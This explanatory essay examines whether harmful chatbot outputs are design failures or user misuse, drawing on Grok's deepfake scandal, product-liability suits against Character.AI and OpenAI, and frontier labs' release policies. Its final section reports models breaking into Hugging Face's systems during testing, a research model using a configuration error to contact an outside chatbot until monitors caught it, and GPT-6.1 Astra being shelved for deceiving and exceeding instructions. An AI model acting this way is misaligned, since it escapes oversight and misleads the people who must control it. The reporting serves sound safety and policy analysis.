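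Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the only one of the Canadian, British and European Union regulators to have reached a finding by early December 2026. In June he found that both companies had broken privacy law, because they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the images and because a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. He acknowledged that they had since added several layers of safeguards, but said they hadn't shown that these worked. He had recommended suspending the tool until the safeguards were ready, but the company declined and he had no power to compel it, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

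Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an inquiry into X on January 12. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, shows the case still open and now focused on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation was also still pending on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

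### Six signs and where they mislead

Someone deciding whether an output shows a design failure can look at six signs. The table applies them to the four cases.

| Sign | Tay | Gemini | Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort the output took | Coordinated, though each message may have been simple | Almost none | Little, under a hostile thread | A photograph and a short request |
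| How common such prompts were | Rare until pranksters arrived | Common | Common on a large social network | Extremely common within days |
| Harm the user supplied | Much of the wording | None | Some of the tone | The photograph and the intention |
| Recurrence | Over many conversations, until the shutdown | Across many prompts | For 16 hours | For months |
| What the developer knew | Abuse was likely, but not this method | Older generators' faults, but not the overcorrection | Earlier prompt changes had gone wrong | Specific cases by December 28 |
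| Safer design available | Stop strangers' messages from shaping public posts | Exempt specific and historical prompts | Remove three lines, filter posts | Refuse sexual edits of real people |

A harmful output points to a design failure if a plain request is enough to produce it, because the safeguard failed without any pressure. Testers can measure effort by recording the number of attempts, the time and the expertise an output took. But low effort can also mean that the model is working as intended. A novelist should be able to get a convincing speech for a racist character in one request, and somebody else could post that speech as their own opinion. Apparent effort can mislead too. xAI presented the substituted words "paint" and "floss" as evidence of adversarial users, but swapping one word takes no skill.

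A harmful output from a common prompt suggests a design failure, because the developer can anticipate the prompt. But frequency is an unreliable sign, since a prompt can become common only after people hear that it produces something shocking. Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on December 31, and 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. A rare prompt can also be an ordinary use of the model. Few people ask about the dose of a drug for a very rare disease, but a patient who asks and gets a wrong answer hasn't misused the model.

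A tester can compare the input with the output to judge how much of the harm the user supplied. Someone who pastes in a hateful paragraph and asks for a spelling check already has the harmful content. With Grok's images, the user supplied an innocent photograph and a few words, and the model produced the harmful part. But this comparison can miss harm the model adds without writing new harmful content. If users did tell Tay to "repeat after me", they supplied every word, but Tay gave those words a public audience and may have learned to use them with other people. A sycophantic model can also make a user's anger more dangerous by agreeing with it.

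An output that returns in fresh conversations, with different wording and for different users, probably comes from the system. Recurrence after a promised fix is stronger evidence. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. However, a steady supply of new jailbreaks may reflect attackers' persistence more than any single fault. A design failure may also happen only once. xAI removed the three lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts after 16 hours. But that case was part of a broader pattern. Earlier, in May 2025, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in its conversations, and xAI had blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised tighter control.

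A developer that knows about a harmful output and leaves it in place has a hard time blaming users. Every image in the *Times* and CCDH estimates dates from after December 28, when xAI and X say they learned of the problem. But judging developers by what they knew is dangerous, because it rewards them for not looking. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes its results will know about hundreds of faults that a careless competitor could truthfully say it never noticed. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". It is fairer to judge developers by what a competent one would have found. By that standard, Microsoft should have expected trouble on Twitter even though it didn't know what method people would use.

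The last sign of a design failure is that a safer design was available at reasonable cost. Some courts ask a similar question about defective products. This sign is the most useful of the six for a release decision because it identifies something the developer can change. After the July 2025 posts, xAI said it had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). If xAI could add such a check within a day of the scandal, it could probably have added it beforehand.

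An easy fix can be a misleading sign of design failure, because fixes look easier once everybody knows what went wrong. A safeguard can also introduce a new fault. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people so that it would serve users worldwide, and this led to historically inaccurate images of Vikings. A developer should therefore test an alternative design on legitimate requests as well as on the ones that went wrong before concluding that it is safer. In Grok's case, a rule against sexual edits of real people would likely have inconvenienced some adults who wanted such pictures of themselves but left nearly all other editing unaffected.

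### Who should answer for what users request

The makers of general tools have a serious argument for holding users responsible for harmful outputs. A general model accepts requests on any subject, so nobody can list all the harmful ones in advance. The model also often lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. It can't determine whether the woman in a photograph is the user, a consenting friend or a stranger. If its developer were held responsible for every bad result, the safest policy would be to refuse anything doubtful, and nurses, novelists and security researchers would be refused help because of a few criminals. The person who chose the victim, wrote the prompt and shared the picture is the one who did wrong, and punishing that person leaves the tool available to everyone else.

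xAI and X made part of this argument to the Canadian regulator. They said that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that the user initiates and determines any use of personal information in an image. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

The argument works best when the model lacks information, but Grok often had the relevant information when it made sexualised images. It produced them even when users explicitly said that the people in them hadn't consented, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). When consent is unknown, a developer still has to choose a default, and refusing a sexual edit of a stranger does much less harm than wrongly making one.

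Users are also hard to punish. Britain has made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, but IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, difficulty getting platforms' data and national borders hinder prosecutions. If only users are responsible, nobody is held accountable when the police can't find them.

The opposing view starts from numbers rather than individual guilt. A developer can't tell which of its users will ask for something vile, but with millions of users it can be sure that some will. The expected number of harmful outputs is:

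number of requests × share of requests that seek the harm × chance that the model complies

The developer largely controls how often the model complies with harmful requests, and can also influence how many requests it receives and what share of them are harmful. A button under every photograph makes requests easier, and a post by the owner can make them wildly popular. If 1% of 10 million requests seek a sexual image of a real person, a model that complies half the time will make 50,000 such images, while one that complies once in a thousand attempts will make 100. The users make the same requests in both cases, so the extra 49,900 images are due to the product. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, similarly concludes from the Canadian findings that organisations may remain accountable when their AI systems enable foreseeable misuse.

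This view is too broad if it relies on scale alone. Email carries an enormous amount of fraud, but few people think that makes email defective. A popular model will also produce more harmful outputs than an equally safe model with fewer users. The argument is convincing for Grok because the harmful outputs were also easy to obtain and easy to prevent. It would be much weaker against a developer whose model refused plain requests and failed only after a skilled team spent three weeks on a new jailbreak.

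A developer preparing a release should treat foreseeable misuse as a design failure when a plain request is enough to produce the harmful output and a safeguard could prevent most of the harm without much inconvenience to other users. Whether an output counts as a design failure or misuse doesn't determine how serious it is. Gemini's inaccurate images of Vikings were entirely Google's doing, but they injured nobody. A jailbreak that yielded instructions for a biological weapon would clearly be misuse, and it could still be reason enough to stop a launch.

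## When does the law treat a harmful output as a product defect?

A court deciding who pays for an injury has to use a legal definition of a design failure, even if the developer has chosen a different one. That definition comes from product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Judges developed this law in cases about cars, tools and medicines, and they are now working out how far it applies to a chatbot's answers.

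### Defects of manufacture, design and warning

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own plans, like a car that leaves the factory with a loose wheel. Such defects are unusual in software because every copy is normally the same, but a server running corrupted weights would have one.

A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every copy shares it. Most complaints about harmful outputs concern design defects, because a model trained to flatter people will flatter anyone who uses it. A product has a warning defect if its maker fails to tell users about a danger they wouldn't expect.

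Companies are often strictly liable for product defects, which means an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A negligence claim does require proof of carelessness. Lawyers usually bring both claims.

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test works well for a kettle whose handle melts, but less well for chatbots, because people disagree about what to expect from them. It could also excuse a well-known fault. If everybody knows that chatbots invent facts, a jury may decide that an invented fact is no worse than a consumer would expect.

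Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The comparison usually depends on a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the company could have built without spending too much or losing too much usefulness. State rules differ, so the same chatbot could be defective in one state but not in another. Many states require the injured person to propose an alternative design, but Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to make one compulsory. California lets claimants use either test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

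Suppose a companion chatbot stays in character during role-play even when a user starts talking about suicide. People have 50 million of these conversations a year, and staying in character leads to ten serious injuries. The developer could add a classifier that interrupts the story and offers a crisis line. The classifier would prevent eight of the injuries, cost $2 million a year, and wrongly interrupt 50,000 harmless stories. If a jury valued each injury at $5 million and each wrongly interrupted story at $1, the classifier would prevent $40 million of harm for about $2 million, so leaving it out would be a design defect.

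Removing role-play altogether would prevent all ten injuries, a benefit of $50 million, but users would lose $100 million if they valued each conversation at $2. A jury could therefore fault the developer for omitting the classifier without faulting it for offering role-play. Juries rarely do such calculations. The number of injuries would be the hardest figure to establish, because it depends on what would have happened to the same people without role-play.

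A company also has to design for foreseeable misuse. Drivers aren't supposed to crash, but carmakers know that some will, so courts expect a car to protect people in a crash. A user's mistake or bad intention doesn't automatically excuse a company that could have expected the behaviour.

### *Garcia* and the line between an app and its words

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he became deeply attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Judges assume at this stage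 that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling means only that those claims could succeed if Garcia proved her allegations.

The defendants argued that the app was a service and that product liability didn't apply. Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat ideas, words or images as products. For example, courts have refused to hold video game makers strictly liable when a game's story allegedly inspired a player to attack somebody. But the software that delivers the words can be a product. Conway cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

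Garcia objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide. She also complained that the app didn't verify ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

That line is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to behaviour that a model learned in training. If a developer's reward signals train a model to agree with suicidal users, the fault comes from a design choice but appears only in the model's words. Conway didn't decide how to classify such a fault. There is a good case for treating it as design, because the developer can measure the tendency across thousands of conversations and reduce it without choosing any particular sentence. A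 publisher has no comparable control over a novel's effect on readers.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive the chatbot's output. In their motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they pointed to a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, even after a minor's suicide. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but it hadn't persuaded her that words strung together by a language model are speech. At that stage of the case, she was "not prepared" to hold that they are.

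In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, since people can value information regardless of who or what wrote it. But a ruling that output is speech wouldn't necessarily defeat a complaint about a missing age check.

Conway's reasoning on negligence bears most directly on release decisions. She found that the defendants, by releasing the app to the public, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. According to Garcia's complaint, the app's founders had asked Google in 2021 to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot they had worked on there, and Google had refused on safety and fairness grounds. That refusal partly supported Conway's finding, as evidence that Google knew the dangers of the later app.

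The case settled before reaching a jury, on January 7, 2026 according to an online tracker of AI speech cases. Lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it.

### *Raine* and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, explains that the parents' strict-liability claim uses the consumer-expectations test.

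OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT hadn't caused the death. It argued, in a passage quoted by TechSpot, that Raine's harm resulted at least partly from his own misuse of the chatbot, including "unforeseeable use". OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of service, which prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide or self-harm, and that the terms include an instruction not to treat ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth.

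In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. A company can easily foresee that a distressed teenager might ask a chatbot about suicide, and OpenAI's ban on such requests suggests that it did. The terms of service may help OpenAI argue that Raine shared the blame, but not that his behaviour was unforeseeable.

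OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company's filing, ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. A jury would have to decide whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. The referrals don't settle that question, because a few harmful replies could have influenced him more than all of them, but his earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to establish what caused his death.

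In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, and the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the group. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that the families were still in court on December 1 and that OpenAI's responsibility was undecided.

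Another of the suits shows how a regression could matter in court. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT caused the 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. If claimants could show that an older model handled such conversations more safely, they could present it as a reasonable alternative design. OpenAI could reply that the older model was worse at other things, but it could hardly claim that the safer behaviour was impossible.

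Foreseeability is harder to judge when a user attacks somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But under the Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, a company's duty can arise from a general, foreseeable type of danger. So the claim may survive even if OpenAI didn't know the gunman's plans, although his own choice to kill makes it harder to hold anyone else responsible.

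### *Walters* and a reader who knew better

Product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property. Someone whose reputation suffers from a false output normally has to sue for defamation, which in the United States requires proving that the speaker was at fault.

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025 on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

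Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, lists what Riehl knew. He had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers, and he knew that chatbots hallucinate and that the lawsuit was more recent than the information available to that version of ChatGPT. As a board member of the foundation, he was well placed to doubt the accusation, and within 90 minutes he knew it was false.

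The warnings mattered because this reader understood them and had other reasons for doubt. An employer who looked up a job applicant and got the same accusation might believe it, even with a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. Cason's reasoning on this point would protect OpenAI much less in such a case.

Her other grounds apply more broadly. She found that Walters hadn't shown fault. She rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a model it knew could make mistakes, since that would amount to strict liability. A claimant would need evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. She also found that Walters couldn't recover damages because he had suffered no actual loss.

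The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta differed from Walters's case because the company had received a complaint. Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and that similar falsehoods continued for months after he told Meta about them. If true, this would have been much better evidence of fault than Walters had, because Meta would have known about a specific false statement rather than a general tendency to produce them. But the parties settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on how quickly a developer must correct a hallucination after learning of it.

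### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* reports that the Florida suit includes negligence and product-liability claims and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

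The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states claim that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They describe its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of rushing out models with too little safety testing.

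Most of the claims rest on consumer-protection law, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the legal theories the complaints share. Some theories involve deception, such as false statements about safety and suitability for teenagers. Others involve unfairness, such as offering an addictive product without adequate age checks or testing, and giving medical and legal advice that is often inaccurate. Arkansas adds claims for negligence and defective design.

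Deception claims could be easier to win than *Raine*, because a state can challenge what OpenAI told the public without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But they are a weaker test of whether a model should be released, because a company can avoid them by promising less. OpenAI could answer part of the states' case by describing ChatGPT's failures frankly, even if ChatGPT kept giving dangerous medical advice. The unfairness claims are more relevant to release because they concern design and testing.

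The states suing OpenAI want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. That demand goes far beyond what a court would ordinarily order over one defective feature.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, conceded that no system can be perfect, and asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) adds OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes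 a day on ChatGPT. We can learn little from this average about the few who use it for hours, who are the most likely to become dependent on it.

These are allegations so far. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the states are relying on the same limited set of known evidence, including chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. If the courts order OpenAI to hand over its internal test results, those could support either side.

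### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so courts there won't have to work out that question as Conway did. National governments have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. Its preamble treats a substantial change through a software update as a new release, so a major new model in an existing chatbot would probably fall under the new rules.

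A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies can't exclude their liability by contract, so a defence based on terms of service would be weaker in Europe than OpenAI hopes in *Raine*. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

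The directive leaves claimants to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it gives them considerable help.

| What the claimant shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Enough evidence to make the claim plausible | Can order the company to disclose relevant evidence |
| The company failed to disclose that evidence | Presumes a defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Presumes a defect |
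| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Presumes a defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Presumes that the defect caused it |
| A defect or causal link is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove | Presumes the defect, the link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter a great deal for generative models because an injured user has no practical way to examine a model's training. The rule on mandatory safety requirements ties liability to laws such as the EU's AI Act, but not automatically to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it.

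A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although individual countries may remove this defence. A developer can't qualify for this defence by testing less than its competitors.

The directive leaves out many of the harms that false and abusive outputs cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Damage to reputation, purely financial loss and invasion of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Walters would have had no claim under it, and a woman shown undressed in an image generated by Grok would have one only if she suffered a recognised psychological injury. The directive separates software from information, and its preamble excludes the content of media files and e-books. European courts may therefore face Conway's problem of deciding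 whether a dangerous answer is a fault in the software or just information it delivered.

### What liability can supply as a release standard

Product liability gives developers a financial reason to look for a safer design before launch, even when users haven't complained. A developer that finds an affordable change that would prevent a serious failure, but leaves it out, will struggle to defend that decision in court. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had already begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations.

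Lawsuits can also expose evidence that companies would otherwise keep private. In *Raine*, OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, but in December 2025 it announced that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Liability is a poor guide to how many failures are acceptable. Suppose an update cuts dangerous replies from 40 per million conversations to 10. Someone harmed by one of the remaining 10 can sue and show a jury the transcript, while the people the update protected will never know it. People who can't get help because a model over-refuses are also unlikely to sue. A developer who thinks only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its model refuse too much.

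Companies also release models faster than courts decide cases. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and their case was still pending in December 2026, by which time OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. A verdict will concern a model that OpenAI has already replaced, although it could still clarify the company's legal duties to suicidal users.

Many claims will never reach a verdict. A settlement can compensate a family quickly and spare them a trial, but it leaves the legal question open. *Garcia* and Starbuck's suit against Meta both settled, so developers still don't know whether a jury would treat a harmful output as a design defect, or how soon they must correct a false one.

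## What do written release rules say must stop a launch?

Written release rules are meant to set out in advance what a developer will do if a test goes badly, whereas courts usually examine a release only after somebody has been hurt. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Several companies now have such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features they share.

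### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and research that speeds up AI development. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable and severe, could not have been realised with the tools of 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

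Each capability has two thresholds. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help that tools available in 2021 couldn't provide. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level.

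So a dangerous capability stops a launch only if the safeguards are insufficient, and OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* preferred this version to the previous one but objected that the parts on safeguards set no level of assurance, which made the framework "not much of a commitment" in practice. That objection seems right, because if a filter catches 97% of attempts to get help with a weapon, two reviewers can disagree about whether the risk is sufficiently minimised, and the framework gives them no way to settle it.

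A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, so stopping a launch that the chief executive wants depends on the board.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause is narrower than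 that description suggests, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards but not remove them, though it still ties OpenAI's standard to what its least careful competitor does.

### The first Critical rating

The Critical rule was first used in August 2026. In July, OpenAI models other than GPT-6 Astra had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and on August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

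The rating was based on several results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system.

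The judgement about safeguards was looser. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, Astra had failed to refuse 8.5% of the hostile cybersecurity prompts. OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring, and limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra was safer than Sol, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for safe enough.

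When OpenAI wrote the framework in 2025, it expected to update it before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewriting was still under way, so OpenAI was working out what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release. Even so, the rule made OpenAI lose weeks of training and do work on safeguards that might otherwise have come later. It didn't provide an independent judge, and even the status of OpenAI's in-house preparedness team is disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI maintains that it remains.

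OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity too, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes in a related item. In 2025 a Critical rating meant halting until standards existed, but by November 2026 it meant releasing with extra safeguards.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's stage reviews

Anthropic had the plainest stop rule in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still foresees delaying development, but mainly if it is ahead of its competitors and considers the risk of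 catastrophe significant. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This is a serious argument about catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model can hurt people no matter who builds it. The argument is much weaker for ordinary harmful outputs, because if Anthropic holds back a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses, it protects its own users from those doses whatever its competitors do.

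The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, AI research and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google must make a safety case before general release, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate. Google says its use of these protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

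OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader system in which both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model in their work, and another before the public can. An article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the safeguards change as development proceeds. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before employees use a model on live company systems, OpenAI tests whether it evades security restrictions and whether monitors would notice. OpenAI may stop training or postpone a release if the evidence is insufficient.

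This system has already stopped work that no capability threshold covered. On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught it within 15 minutes, people began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

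| Rule | What triggers a stop | Who decides | How it can give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | The chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Too little evidence that the model and its safeguards are safe for the next stage | OpenAI, with possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI judges how much evidence is enough |
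| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Significant risk of catastrophe while Anthropic leads | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic need not pause alone if competitors carry on |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | A corporate governance body | Google may adapt its protocols to what others do |

### Where ordinary harmful outputs fall

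The strictest of these rules concern disasters. No capability threshold covers a model that invents court cases or encourages a user's delusions, so people inside the company decide case by case whether the behavior is bad enough to delay a launch.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk almost guarantee this result. A wrong drug dose may kill one person, and medical misinformation is older than chatbots, so false medical advice is neither "severe" nor "net new" in the framework's sense. There is a decent case for the exclusion, because ordinary harms vary with the product and the user, and a developer that hosts its model can often correct them after release, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. But small harms add up, and a threshold written for single disasters doesn't count them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, sets a lower bar that includes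 a material contribution to more than 50 deaths from a single incident, a criterion that sixty deaths after sixty separate conversations still wouldn't meet.

Of all the risks in these frameworks, manipulation is the closest to ordinary harmful output, and at OpenAI it has the weakest rule. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for persuasion, but the company removed the category in 2025, explaining that the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", arguing that needing society's help doesn't excuse the developer. Google's framework includes manipulation. OpenAI's document for regulators also lists it, but the company calls its approach "exploratory", has set no tiers for it, and expects monitoring after release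 to help more than testing beforehand.

The clearest exception to the pattern is GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Jackson, it scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Deceptive reports are false outputs, so a developer can decide to block a release over false outputs even where no capability threshold applies. In May 2025, OpenAI had also promised to treat behavioural faults as launch-blocking. But outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI will hold the next one to the same standard.

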